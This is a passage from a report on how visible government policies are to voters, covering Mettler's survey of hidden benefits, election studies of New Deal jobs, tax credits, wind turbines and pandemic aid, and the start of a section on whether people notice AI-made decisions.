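Mettler thinks this harms democracy because the companies that profit know what they stand to lose and most citizens don't. Mortgage lenders and real estate agents follow every proposal to limit the mortgage deduction, while homeowners who gain little from it and renters who gain nothing mostly don't take part in the debate. Voters also can't reward politicians for help they haven't noticed.

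Schmitt gives an example of the missing reward. In 2001 the government sent taxpayers letters announcing that Congress had passed, and President George W. Bush had signed, a tax cut, and then mailed checks of up to $600. The Obama administration's 2009 tax cut reached most workers through slightly larger paychecks, with no letter or check. It was worth up to $400 a year to a single worker, or about $8 a week. In one poll only 12 percent of voters knew that their taxes had gone down. Most people seem not to have noticed the money, even though the administration had every reason to want them to. Poor traceability wasn't the main problem, since a president had proposed the cut and Congress had voted on it.

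### The 2008 survey

Mettler's best-known evidence comes from a survey that Cornell's Survey Research Institute carried out in 2008. Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, describe how it worked. The interviewers began by remarking that some people report having used a government social program at some point in their lives and others report that they never have. They then asked, "have you ever used a government social program, or not?" Fifty-seven percent of respondents said they had not. Later the interviewers went through 21 federal programs one at a time, with a description for anyone who hesitated. Of the people who had said no, about 94 percent had used at least one program on the list. (Mettler and Koch give 95 or 96 percent in different places, which makes no difference to the argument.)

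The institute interviewed 1,400 people for the survey, including a random national sample of 1,000, 200 extra people aged 18 to 34, and 200 extra people from households with incomes below $35,000. The Journalist's Resource gives the survey's size as 1,000, which counts only the national sample. The headline percentages use all 1,400 people, with weights to correct for the additions. Mettler and Koch's statistical models use between 1,189 and 1,262 of them, presumably because some people skipped questions.

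After the general question, the interviewers asked about each program separately. Klein reports that they then repeated the general question and 96 percent said yes, but they never repeated it. The researchers classed the mortgage deduction as a government social program, so a respondent who disagreed with them about what the phrase covers could still have answered every question truthfully.

The headline figure also depends on how many kinds of help the researchers count. Carr (2016), in *The Invisible Hand of Government*, asked 812 New Jersey residents a similar question. Nearly 60 percent said they had never used a government social program, about the same share as in 2008, but only 68 percent of those people had used one on Carr's list. Part of the difference is probably because Carr's list omits employers' health and retirement plans, which Mettler counted and which cover a large share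 of working Americans.

The breakdown by program attracted the most attention. Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) reprinted the 2008 percentages, and the table shows most of them beside Carr's. Each figure is the percentage of a program's users who said they had never used a government social program.

| Program | What the user receives | United States, 2008 | New Jersey, 2016 |
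|---|---|---|---|
| 529 and Coverdell accounts (college savings) | Lower tax | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Lower tax | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| Hope and Lifetime Learning credits (tuition) | Lower tax | 59.6 | 71.2 |
| Student loans | Subsidized loan | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Child and dependent care credit | Lower tax | 51.7 | 59.3 |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Lower tax or a refund | 47.1 | 54.1 |
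| Social Security, retirement and survivors | Monthly payment | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Pell Grants | Grant for college | 43.1 | 52.1 |
| Unemployment insurance | Regular payment | 43.0 | 49.3 |
| GI Bill (education for veterans) | Tuition and training | 40.3 | 61.3 |
| Medicare | Health insurance | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Head Start | Preschool place | 37.2 | 41.1 |
| Social Security, disability | Monthly payment | 28.7 | 41.5 (with a related program) |
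| Medicaid | Health insurance | 27.8 | 34.2 |
| Subsidized housing | Lower rent | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Food stamps | Money for groceries | 25.4 | 26.0 |

The order is similar in both surveys, and it broadly fits Mettler's theory. Tax breaks and loans are at the top, and programs that pay people or provide a service are lower down. The large jump for the GI Bill may not mean much, because few of Carr's respondents can have used it.

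### Why do people deny using obviously public programs?

The lower half of the table is harder to explain. Social Security sends retired people a monthly federal payment, yet 44 percent of its recipients said they had never used a government social program. So did a quarter of the people who had used food stamps. The widest gap between neighboring programs in 2008 is between Head Start and disability insurance, which are both direct programs, rather than between the hidden programs and the rest.

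The percentages are also easy to misread, because most people had used several programs but answered the general question only once. A retired homeowner who said no is counted as a denial for both Social Security and the mortgage deduction. Someone who lived on food stamps at 20 and deducted mortgage interest at 40 might have said yes because of the food stamps, which would lower the denial rate for the mortgage deduction.

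Sorting people by the kinds of program they had used gives a clearer picture. Mettler and Koch report the mix of program types separately for those who said no and those who said yes. Combining their figures with the overall split of 57 to 43 gives the approximate share of each type's users who said no.

| What the person had used | Percent of those who said no | Percent of those who said yes | Share of the group that said no |
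|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the list | 5 | 1 | 87% |
| Only submerged programs | 35 | 7 | 87% |
| Only direct programs | 7 | 11 | 46% |
| Both kinds | 52 | 80 | 46% |

People who had used only submerged programs said no about as often as people who had used nothing, though the figure for the latter is rough because there were so few of them. Among people who had used direct programs, also having used submerged ones made no visible difference. This supports Mettler more strongly than the ranking by program does, because it suggests that submerged benefits hardly register when people answer the question.

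But nearly half of the people who had used a direct program also said no, and they make up 59 percent of everyone who said no. Hidden delivery through the tax code or a bank can't explain their answers.

Mettler and Koch think direct programs can be partly hidden too. The Roosevelt administration deliberately made Social Security look like private insurance by taking contributions from wages and tying benefits to past earnings. In 2010, about a quarter of people on Medicare had their coverage through a private insurer. People spend food stamps at ordinary supermarkets. Mettler and Koch think people recognize government most readily when they have to deal with officials often and at length to get a benefit and keep it.

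The two parts of Social Security offer a rough test. Workers earn disability insurance and pensions through the same payroll contributions, and the same agency pays both, but a disability claim involves much more scrutiny. In 2008, 29 percent of people who had received disability insurance denied having used a government program, compared with 44 percent of those who had received pensions, as Mettler and Koch would expect. However, disabled people are often poor enough to have also used Medicaid or food stamps, which could have led them to acknowledge using a government program. In New Jersey the difference was under four points, though Carr combined disability insurance with a related program and warns that few respondents had used either.

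Some people had probably forgotten. The general question came at the start of the interview, while later questions named each program and could remind a person of a few months on unemployment benefits long ago. Others may have taken "government social program" to mean welfare for the poor. That reading would produce much the same ranking of programs as hidden design would, because the programs that require the most contact with officials are mostly for poor people. Pell Grants and the Earned Income Tax Credit are exceptions that slightly favor Mettler and Koch's explanation. Both depend on having a limited income, yet more than 40 percent of their users answered no to the general question.

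### Visibility, ideology and knowledge

Mettler and Koch tried to separate these influences statistically, because people's circumstances affect which programs they use and possibly also how they talk about government. They first used income, education, age, gender, race and ethnicity to predict how many direct and how many submerged programs each person had used. They then tested whether those predicted numbers were associated with answering yes or no, leaving income itself out of this step. This method works only if income affects the answer solely through the programs people use. People with a higher predicted number of direct programs were more likely to answer yes, and people with a higher predicted number of submerged programs were less likely to.

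These two results amount to one confirmation of the theory, because both predictions use the same personal characteristics, except that income is missing from the second step. People with higher incomes use fewer direct programs and more submerged ones, so both models detect the same pattern, in which people with higher incomes are more likely to answer no than otherwise similar people with lower incomes. In the published results, the two models fit the data identically and give the same estimates for ideology and political knowledge. The difference between visible and hidden program design could produce this pattern, but so could better-off people's reluctance to associate themselves with social programs. Mettler and Koch report that income did not significantly predict the answer in a one-step model, which is some evidence against the reluctance explanation.

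In the same models, people with similar histories of program use answered quite differently depending on their political views. The predicted chance of saying yes was 31 percent for an extreme conservative and 54 percent for an extreme liberal. It was 35 percent for people with a very unfavorable view of welfare and 48 percent for those with a very favorable one. Party membership made no significant difference once the models included ideology.

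Political knowledge mattered about as much as ideology. The interviewers asked four factual questions, such as who decides whether a law is constitutional. The chance of saying yes rose from about 30 percent among people who got one right to more than 50 percent among people who got all four right. This supports Mettler's case, because if people said no out of pride or dislike of welfare, well-informed people would have no obvious reason to say yes more often. But well-informed people may simply be better at guessing what a researcher means by a government social program.

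Medicare recipients were more likely to say yes than similar people who had not used it. So the man who told a South Carolina congressman at a public meeting in 2009 to keep his "government hands off my Medicare" doesn't seem to have been typical, though commentators often quoted him as a sign of general confusion.

All of this rests on one question in one survey. Mettler and Koch say so themselves and call for experiments with different wording.

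### Experiments on the reasons for denial

SoRelle and Shanks (2024), in *The policy acknowledgement gap*, ran survey experiments on why people deny using government programs. They group the possible reasons under delivery, definition and desirability. Delivery is Mettler's explanation, that people don't realize government provides a benefit because it comes through a market or a private company. Definition concerns what people think counts as a government social program. Desirability covers the wish not to see oneself, or be seen by others, as a recipient. It includes motivated reasoning, where people interpret facts to fit what they already believe, and social desirability bias, where they give the answer they think will look better.

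An experiment can separate these more cleanly than the 2008 survey could. Researchers randomly assign people to different questions or information, so differences in their answers are unlikely to come from income or past program use. SoRelle and Shanks found support for several mechanisms at once. They also found a partisan gap in acknowledging program use. The gap appeared under a variety of conditions and persisted through treatments designed to shrink it.

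That gap persisted even when government's part was plain, which suggests that hidden delivery isn't the whole explanation and that some people resist the label for reasons clearer delivery can't change. *Partisanship, Deservingness, and the Attitudinal Policy Feedback Process for Social Policy* points to a possible reason, reporting that Republicans tend to see themselves as "makers" who pay for a system that benefits undeserving "takers", and that they express more negative feelings about using social programs than Democrats do. In 2008, ideology mattered but party did not, perhaps because the two matched less closely among American voters then than they do now.

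Shame about particular programs also affects survey answers. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2026) found that welfare recipients are less likely to conceal their participation in surveys when more people in their local network also take part. It presents evidence against explanations other than stigma. But simple concealment can't account for much of Mettler's table. The food stamp users who denied using a government social program said later in the same interview that they had used food stamps. If they were embarrassed, it was apparently by the general label, not the program. People who hid their food stamp use in both answers don't appear in that row.

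### Is a tax break a benefit?

Many people reject the idea that a tax deduction is help from government. When Sides (2012), in *The 96 Percent*, publicized a newspaper article written with Mettler about these findings, several readers objected that a deduction only lets people keep more of their own money. One reader imagined Congress raising everyone's tax rate by 1 percent and giving everyone a matching 1 percent deduction. Nobody's finances would change, but Mettler's method would count everyone in the country as having relied on government.

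Sides replied that the main point holds even if tax breaks are excluded, because large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats have used direct programs. In the 2008 survey, 73 percent of all respondents had used at least one direct program. Mettler answers that most of these tax breaks, like food stamps, go only to people in particular circumstances. A homeowner with a mortgage pays less tax than a renter with the same income because Congress chose to favor the homeowner.

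That answers the counterexample fairly well, but the objection still weakens the survey as evidence about what people can see. A homeowner may know that Congress created the mortgage deduction, and even vote to protect it, but still say no to Mettler's question because a tax cut isn't a "program". Traceability depends on whether people know that a political decision changed their finances. The question doesn't measure that, so the 60 percent figure for the mortgage deduction is probably too high as an estimate of how many homeowners can't see government's part in it.

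### What people at a tax clinic understood

Fieldwork can get closer to what recipients know. In the conference paper *Policy Feedback and Tax Credits*, Laws (2019) draws on experience running a free tax clinic in Hartford, Connecticut, where the median client household had an income of $14,523. Many clients were eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, worth up to $6,431 to a family with children. They expected a refund and had often already decided to spend it on debts, a car repair or a deposit on an apartment.

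Clients usually couldn't say where the money came from. The refund arrives as one payment, which can combine the Earned Income Tax Credit, the Child Tax Credit and excess tax that employers had withheld. Clients compared the total with last year's and seldom mentioned any credit by name. The money was highly visible but only partly traceable. They could tell that it came through the tax system, but a politician who had voted to expand one of the credits would have had trouble getting recognition for it.

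These clients saw government mainly as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which might audit them and take the refund away. Commercial tax preparers advertised that they would win customers every credit they deserved. A family could easily end up grateful to the preparer and wary of the government that was paying the refund.

Laws is cautious about generalizing from this because free clinics handle at most 4 percent of returns and often share a building with other social services, which could lead clients to think of the refund as another public benefit. The findings also conflict with Mettler less than they might seem to, because she accepts that the Earned Income Tax Credit is easier to see than other tax breaks since it comes as a lump sum, and in 2008 its users had the lowest denial rate of any submerged program. The clinic findings do show that "submerged" is a matter of degree, and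 that people can see a benefit clearly without knowing which policy produced it.

Mettler's later work also moved partly away from the idea that people simply don't see government's role. In an interview with Farrell, *Citizens feel disconnected from government*, she says Americans appreciate the social policies they use but tend to leave them out when they judge government as a whole. She adds that people who have used several submerged policies are among the most active in politics, while those most aware of government's help take part least. Politicians therefore hear disproportionately from voters who don't think government has done much for them.

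### Hidden benefits and hidden harms

Nearly everyone in this research had received something, which limits what we can learn from it about harm. A homeowner who pays $2,500 less tax has no reason to ask why, so the benefit isn't visible in Pierson's sense. People who lose something usually want to know the cause. The clients in Hartford felt entitled to a refund about as large as the previous year's, and they often thought changes in the amount were arbitrary and unfair.

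Several of the reasons for denying a benefit also don't apply to a harm. Someone who dislikes the thought of depending on government has no such motive to deny that government has hurt them, and may be eager to say so. Harms also attract people who want to publicize them, such as lawyers and opposition candidates, whereas the industries that profit from a tax break would rather nobody discussed it. So the 60 percent of mortgage deduction users who denied using a social program can't serve as an estimate of how many people would fail to trace a harm of the same size, and the true figure could well be lower.

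Once people notice a change, though, they face much the same obstacles to tracing it to a policy, whether it helped or hurt them. A bank, an employer or a tax preparer still stands between them and the policy, and the rules are just as complicated for someone who is angry. One of Laws's clients had received a small raise and worked a lot of overtime, and then found that he owed tax instead of getting a refund. "I been doing better, and now they're saying I owe them," he said. The tax preparer explained that too little had been withheld from his paychecks, but the client stayed focused on the injustice of having to pay. He had noticed the loss at once and had a strong reason to ask about it, but he didn't connect it with its cause even after being told.

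The research on hidden benefits probably applies more directly to harms that don't feel like losses. Consumers who missed out on cheaper energy in the 1970s could not compare their bills with the lower ones they would otherwise have received. In the hypothetical benefits agency, a claimant whom the software refuses will want an explanation. But a claimant who is paid promptly, though slightly less than a careful official would have approved, has no more reason to ask about the payment than the homeowner has to ask about the deduction.

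## Does traceability change how people vote and how legislators choose?

Surveys about what people recognize as government programs can't settle whether traceability matters in elections, because someone who tells an interviewer that they have never used a program may still vote for the party that created one. Researchers have to compare how people vote under a policy that is easy to trace with how they vote under a similar policy that isn't, and until recently almost nobody had. Hamel points out that nearly all studies of benefits and voting had looked at food stamps, Medicaid, disaster relief and other help that government delivers directly. Several found that the benefits won votes, but that doesn't show that hidden benefits would have won fewer.

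### Two New Deal job programs

Hamel compared two programs from the Great Depression, the Works Progress Administration (WPA) and the Public Works Administration (PWA). Both created jobs by building roads, schools and hospitals. Together they spent $12 billion between 1933 and 1939, about two-thirds of it through the WPA. President Franklin Roosevelt championed both, most Democrats in Congress backed them and most Republicans opposed them. So under either program, a worker who credited government for a job would have known which party to thank.

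The programs differed in who did the hiring. People who wanted WPA work applied and interviewed at a local relief agency, became federal employees and received a weekly check from the government. The PWA paid private construction firms, which hired their own workers. Only about 35 percent of its money went to wages at the building site. Much of the rest bought materials, and every two hours of work at a site led to about five more hours in mills, factories and railroads. The PWA conceded in 1939 that factory workers "had no way of knowing" that the PWA was funding their wages.

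No records show how individual WPA workers voted, so Hamel used county results from presidential elections from 1916 to 1944. Because counties with more WPA money might have been more Democratic all along, Hamel used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each county's vote changed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| County | Democratic vote before the program | Democratic vote after | Change |
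|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy WPA spending | 48% | 61% | +13 |
| Light WPA spending | 52% | 63% | +11 |

The county with heavy spending is still the less Democratic of the two, but its Democratic vote rose by 2 points more, and those 2 points are the estimated effect of the program. The estimate is right only if the Democratic vote would have risen by the same amount in both counties without the program, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the counties' votes moved together before the program existed, and in Hamel's study they did.

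This assumption is hard to defend for the 1930s, because cities, Black voters, immigrants and the unemployed were all moving toward the Democrats for many reasons. Hamel therefore compared each county only with counties in the same state whose populations were similar in these respects in 1930.

On this comparison, moving from the 10th percentile of WPA spending ($10.34 per resident) to the 90th ($89.47) raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.46 percentage points. Hamel measured spending on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of spending raised the share by roughly half a point. Hamel found no effect in 1936, when the WPA had yet to spend much of its money, and similar effects in 1940 and 1944. PWA spending also appeared to help the Democrats, but adjusting for population removed about 90 percent of that association, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

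An effect of 1.46 points would not have changed who won the presidency in those years, since Roosevelt won by about 10 points in 1940 and more than 7 in 1944. But it could decide a close race for a lower office, and Hamel found that the WPA also helped Democratic candidates for governor.

### Was it really traceability?

The WPA and the PWA also employed different kinds of people. About 95 percent of WPA workers came from the relief rolls, and 77 percent were unskilled. On PWA projects, skilled workers earned about 62 percent of the wages. A job is probably worth more to someone with no other income, so the WPA might have won more votes even if the PWA had mailed government checks too.

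To reduce this problem, Hamel compared the two programs' school construction projects in California. Research assistants identified the schools in the records of 9,791 WPA projects and in the PWA's records. The WPA used more skilled workers on public buildings than on its other projects, which made the two workforces more alike. WPA spending on schools was again associated with larger Democratic gains than PWA spending was. But California has only 58 counties. The WPA's effect was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of elections Hamel tested, and the difference between the programs was not significant in either. The theory is about that difference, so the California results are consistent with it but add little evidence for it.

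Other checks are more convincing. Proposed spending on California projects that the WPA turned down had no effect on voting, so the result doesn't seem to come from the kind of county that applied for projects. Bank deposits grew no faster where the WPA spent more, so it is unlikely that voters were rewarding a better local economy. The WPA also helped Democratic candidates for governor most in states with a Republican governor. If voters had just rewarded whoever was in power, the spending would have helped the Republican.

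A weakness on the PWA side of the comparison is harder to fix, because many of the people who owed their wages to the PWA lived far from the projects. Bridges over San Francisco Bay, for example, brought orders to steel mills in Pennsylvania, and any gratitude there would not appear in California's vote. Hamel tried to correct for this by counting only on-site wages, but the only available figure was the national 35 percent, which Hamel applied to every county. The adjusted measure therefore ranks the counties as before and can't show where the workers lived.

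Because the WPA controlled jobs directly, some workers may also have voted Democratic because a supervisor told them to. Republicans charged that the WPA was a campaign organization in disguise, and in 1939, after reports that its officials had pressed workers for support, Congress passed the Hatch Act, which restricted federal employees' political activity. But pressure from supervisors can't easily account for the effect in 1944, which was as large as in 1940 even though the WPA had closed the year before.

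This is good evidence that the more traceable program won more votes, but weaker evidence that traceability was the reason. The nationwide effect also shrinks when Hamel divides counties into those with above-average and below-average spending, and most of it appears in the counties where spending was highest.

### A tax credit that won votes anyway

If delivery through the tax code hides a benefit, politicians who create a tax credit should gain little voter support from it. Rendleman and Yoder (2024), in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders’ Electoral Fortunes?*, tested this with state versions of the Earned Income Tax Credit. By 2018, 29 states had their own credit, usually set as a percentage of the federal one, from 3% in Montana to 125% in South Carolina. Because states adopted their credits in different years, under governors of both parties, Rendleman and Yoder could use difference-in-differences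 to estimate whether the governor's party did better after adoption than it would have done without the credit.

The main estimate, averaged over all the years after adoption, was close to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.9. It stayed close to zero in comparisons limited to counties with similar populations, counties in the same region, or neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border.

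The average understates the early gain. One year after a state introduced its credit, the governor's party gained about 9.9 points (confidence interval 4.6 to 15.3), but the effect returned to zero in later years.

A gain of 9.9 points is too large to take at face value. About one federal tax return in six claims the credit, and people who claim it vote less often than others. Even if they made up a sixth of voters, the governor's support among them would have had to rise by nearly 60 points to produce the whole gain. Some of it must have come from other voters, or from whatever else was happening in those states. The estimate also depends on states that elected a governor exactly one year after adoption, and there can't have been many, because most states elect governors every four years. The gain may well be real but much smaller.

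Survey data show a similar effect of a more believable size. Rendleman and Yoder used the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, to measure how people rated their governors between 2008 and 2018. On a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), approval rose by 0.06 after a state introduced a credit. This is roughly equivalent to one person in six moving up one step on a four-point scale. Among people eligible for the credit, approval rose by 0.05. It also seemed to rise among people who weren't eligible, though that result was not statistically significant.

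If traceability matters, the response should be stronger where the credit is easier to notice and to connect with government. Rendleman and Yoder found several signs of this:

- A more generous credit won more votes, although the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in generosity was worth about 0.3 points to the governor's party.
- Some states require that workers be told they may qualify for the federal credit. Eligible people in those states approved of their governors more after a state credit arrived than eligible people elsewhere did. The laws made no detectable difference among people who were not eligible.
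- Eligible people also approved more of their governors in counties where many others claimed the credit, perhaps because neighbors talked about it.

The finding about notification laws is the closest of these to a test of traceability, but only five states introduced a credit during the survey years. One of them was California, which had a notification law, so much of the result may depend on one large state. The notices describe the federal credit, which Congress created, so if they made people more grateful to the governor, some of that gratitude was misdirected.

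On the whole, though, voters seem to have credited the right official. Eligible people did not become more favorable to the president or to their member of the House of Representatives, as they might have if extra money had just put them in a better mood. (Approval of senators did rise, but it had been on different trends in the two groups of states beforehand, so Rendleman and Yoder don't attribute the rise to the credit.)

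### Do these findings conflict?

Hamel cites an earlier version of the tax credit study as evidence against the theory, since people rewarded governors for a benefit that belongs to Mettler's submerged state. Timing seems to reduce the conflict, because a new credit is more visible than an old one. The governor holds a signing ceremony, newspapers report it, and claimants see their refund go up. Three years later people expect the refund, as they did at the Hartford tax clinic, and few could say how much of it comes from the state. Rendleman and Yoder themselves suggest that such a credit can win support before it becomes submerged. They also found that later changes in a credit's generosity had no detectable effect on votes or approval, which fits this account, because raising a credit from 10 to 15 percent gets less publicity than creating one.

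The fading could have other explanations. The opposing party may have promised to keep the credit, so that voters no longer had to support the governor's party to protect it. Voters may also respond to improvements and then take them for granted, even when they understand where the money comes from. WPA jobs had political effects for years, but a job supports a household. A state credit worth 10 percent of the federal one paid a family at most $643 in 2018. The difference in how long the effects lasted could therefore be due as much to the size of the benefit as to how easily voters could trace it.

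A cleaner test would keep the benefit the same and change only how people receive it. Hamel suggests using the federal Child Tax Credit, which normally reduces a family's tax bill but arrived as monthly payments for part of 2021. That case isn't a perfect test, because Congress also made the credit larger that year.

The tax credit study shows that voters can reward politicians for a benefit in the tax code, though hidden delivery seems to make the reward smaller or shorter-lived.

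### Legislators care about traceability and voters don't ask for it

Arnold's theory is as much about legislators as about voters, since it holds that legislators anticipate what voters might later trace. Matto Mildenberger and Alexander Sahn tested this in *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, published in a political science journal in November 2025, with two survey experiments on how a policy's attributes affect people's preferences. One attribute was policy traceability, which is whether voters could connect the policy's effects with what legislators did. Another was problem traceability, which is whether the problem the policy addresses could itself be linked to the actions of political elites. For instance, a backlog of benefit claims has high problem traceability if it was caused by the legislature cutting the agency's staff, and low if it was caused by a recession.

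Political elites responded to both kinds of traceability, while prospective voters were indifferent to both. The two groups had similar preferences on the other attributes, so elites differed specifically in paying attention to traceability, as you would expect of people whose jobs depend on elections.

The experiment measured whether people prefer a policy because it is traceable, not whether they can work out who caused something that has happened to them. It therefore doesn't show that voters can't trace effects to politicians. People may not care about traceability when choosing a policy but still look for who is responsible once it harms them. Arnold's theory requires only that voters might connect a bad effect with a politician and that politicians fear they will, so it can hold even if voters don't prefer traceable policies.

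If voters don't mind whether a policy is traceable when politicians propose it, a legislator can choose a less traceable version without losing support at the time. Voters can then penalize the legislator only later, if they manage to trace the effect anyway, which the legislator's choice has made less likely.

The result also helps interpret Clinton and Tessin's failure to find much "fire alarm" oversight, since elites who respond to traceability in an experiment are at least aware of the threat. But answering a survey has no consequences and involves none of the pressure from party leaders, donors and deadlines that comes with a real vote, so the experiments can't show how often this concern changes a law.

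Some of what politicians believe about voters gives them less reason to hide their decisions. *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, as summarized on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, compares elected officials with ordinary citizens in several countries. Officials were more inclined to think that voters focus on the short term and are blindly retrospective, meaning that they punish governments for bad events whether or not the government had any control over them. A politician who fully believed both would see little point in hiding a decision, because voters would punish the government for the harm anyway, but would have good reason to delay the harm until after the next election.

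### Wind turbines in Ontario

The studies of jobs and tax credits concern benefits, but the harder question for accountability is how voters respond to burdens. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) studies a policy that benefits everyone a little and burdens a few. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that paid generous prices for renewable electricity and took away most of local councils' power to block wind turbines. Developers then put turbines in rural communities, some of which fiercely objected, and the province held an election in 2011.

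Communities had little say in where turbines went, so their placement worked as a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign people to different conditions roughly as a researcher would. Places with turbines might still have differed from places without them in other ways, so Stokes also used wind strength to predict where developers would build. Strong wind attracts developers, but there is no obvious reason why wind alone would turn people against the Liberals.

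PoliSciData, a site for teaching political analysis, reports that the governing party lost about 4 to 10 percent among people living within three kilometers of turbines. Voters seem to have known which government was responsible, since they punished the provincial government that had adopted the policy and not another level.

So voters can trace a cost correctly without understanding electricity pricing, at least when they can see the cost from home and one party passed the law two years earlier. Stokes compared places with and without turbines, not visible and hidden costs, so we can't tell from Ontario what would have happened if the same cost had been spread thinly over everyone's electricity bills. The case also shows that voters who trace a cost accurately don't necessarily judge the policy fairly as a group. People near the turbines had a strong reason to vote against the government,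 while the much larger number who supported climate policy had only a weak reason to vote for it.

Similar reactions have occurred elsewhere. *Exposure to Climate Policy Costs and Public Backlash* (2026), on Germany's 2023 proposal to ban installing fossil-fuel heating, notes that people often punish governments for climate policies that affect them directly. A review from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Both local and widely spread costs can hurt governing parties, but targeted subsidies may prevent the backlash.

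The review cites a study by Italo Colantone and colleagues that uses data on individuals, which Hamel lacked. When Milan banned older diesel cars from most of the city, owners of the banned cars became 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the League, a right-wing party that had opposed the ban, than owners of similar cars that were still legal. Owners who received compensation did not shift toward the League. Compensation didn't make the ban harder to trace, so this result suggests that these voters cared more about being left with the cost than about who had imposed it.

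Distance matters for benefits too. *Institutional Lockdown* (Lewis, 2025) summarizes work by Hamel and Lanie Richards on earmarks, the funds that members of Congress direct to particular local projects, such as a bridge or clinic. Earmarks were associated with slightly more votes for the incumbent in geographically small House districts, where more voters live near a given project, but made no difference in large ones.

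### Credit for somebody else's money

Voters can also reward politicians for effects those politicians did little to cause. The largest recent case may be the nearly $1 trillion in aid that the US government gave to states and local governments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Clemens, Payson and Veuger (2024) asked in *Aid for Incumbents* whether the money helped the politicians in office.

A badly hit state might receive more aid and also be angrier with its politicians, so simply comparing states by how much aid they got would not isolate the effect of the aid. The three researchers instead used the fact that small states have more members of Congress per resident. In 2020, Wyoming had about 5.2 senators and representatives per million residents, and California had about 1.4. The formulas for pandemic aid favored states with more representation, so part of the difference in aid had nothing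 to do with how well anyone had governed. According to their brief for the Cato Institute, each additional member per million residents brought a state roughly $1,000 more per resident.

Each extra $1,000 of pandemic aid per resident raised the vote share of incumbents, including governors and members of both chambers of Congress, by 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points in the 2020 to 2022 elections. Incumbents in overrepresented states had a small advantage before the pandemic, and it grew considerably once the aid arrived. The Cato brief roughly estimates that incumbent parties would have lost five more Senate seats and seven more governorships if every state had received as little aid per person as the least represented states.

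Unlike members of Congress, governors had not voted on the aid, though they had some say in how their states spent it and might deserve credit for spending it well. But states received the extra money that the study measures because of their population size, so voters who rewarded a governor for its effects were rewarding something the governor did not control.

It isn't clear what these voters noticed. The Cato brief suggests that people in states with more aid had more disposable income and somewhat lower death rates. Yet Clemens, Hoxie and Veuger, in *Was Pandemic Fiscal Relief Effective Fiscal Stimulus?*, estimated that the aid had about zero effect on total income. NBER's *Federal Fiscal Aid to State and Local Governments and COVID-19 Mortality* reports 26 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents for each extra $1,000. That is an important benefit, but it means one person saved in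 about 3,800, and nobody knows who that person was. Voters may have responded to schools that kept their staff, taxes that didn't rise, or governors announcing new projects.

The estimate could also be too high. Small states differ from large ones in many ways that mattered during a pandemic, and the researchers could adjust for only some of them, such as population density and how strict the early restrictions were. Taken literally, their figures imply that the difference in representation between Wyoming and California was worth roughly 10 to 15 points to an incumbent, which seems too large.

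Voters can credit the wrong party as well as the wrong office. Hamel cites research by Michael Shepherd on Medicaid, which many states opened to more people under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The expansion increased support for Democrats even where Republicans alone had enacted it. Voters were only partly mistaken, since Democrats in Washington had passed the act and the federal government paid most of the cost. Still, state politicians who enact a popular policy can end up helping the other party.

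The evidence for the most famous example of misplaced blame is weaker. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters in New Jersey's beach towns turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 because shark attacks that summer had ruined the tourist season. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later reexamined the evidence and found little support for the claim. Voters do sometimes misassign credit or blame, but they may be less arbitrary than the shark story suggested.

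### Does the tracing have to be right?

Voters need to feel an effect and connect it with an incumbent before it changes their votes, but the connection evidently doesn't have to be correct. The effect also has to happen, so damage that was prevented gives them nothing to credit an incumbent for. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although preparedness prevented far more damage per dollar.

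Changes in how people vote give politicians a reason to avoid a harmful decision only if they expect to do worse in elections after making it than after refusing. Voters who blame whoever is in power can create that difference, but only if the harm arrives while the people who caused it are still in power.

A simple model shows how quickly delay removes the incentive. Suppose that two parties compete, that one of them makes a harmful decision alone, and that voters take b points from whichever party is in office when the harm appears. Let s be the chance that the party that made the decision is still in office then. With probability s it loses b points. With probability 1 − s its rival loses them instead, which helps it by the same amount. Its expected penalty is therefore:

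s × b − (1 − s) × b = (2s − 1) × b

If the party in office loses 6 points because of the harm, and the harm appears within the same term, so that s is 0.95, the expected penalty is 5.4 points. If the harm appears ten years later and either party is equally likely to be in office, s is 0.5 and the expected penalty is zero. Voters are just as angry and just as many change their votes, but the party that made the decision has no electoral reason to regret it. If both parties supported the decision, the penalty is zero however soon the harm appears.

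If some voters can work out which party made a harmful decision, they will hold it against that party whether or not it is still in office. Slow effects therefore discipline politicians only if voters trace them correctly, while for quick effects it may be enough that voters feel the harm and blame the incumbent.

Most of the tests cover quick effects. Ontario's voters judged a two-year-old law, governors gained from tax credits after one year, and pandemic aid arrived within two years of the elections it influenced. The WPA's effect lasted longest, but the jobs had started within months, and the same president was on the ballot each time. None of the tests covers a harm that took ten years to appear, or a decision not to act.

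## Do people notice when AI decides for them or affects them?

Voters have to notice an effect of AI before they can trace it to anyone. Someone can worry a lot about AI and use a chatbot every day without knowing that software rejected their last job application. Pollsters have measured worry about AI and use of it fairly well, but they have learned much less about whether people know when AI shaped a particular decision about them. Arnold's first condition requires that kind of noticing.

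### Worry about AI in general

AI is highly visible as a subject. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

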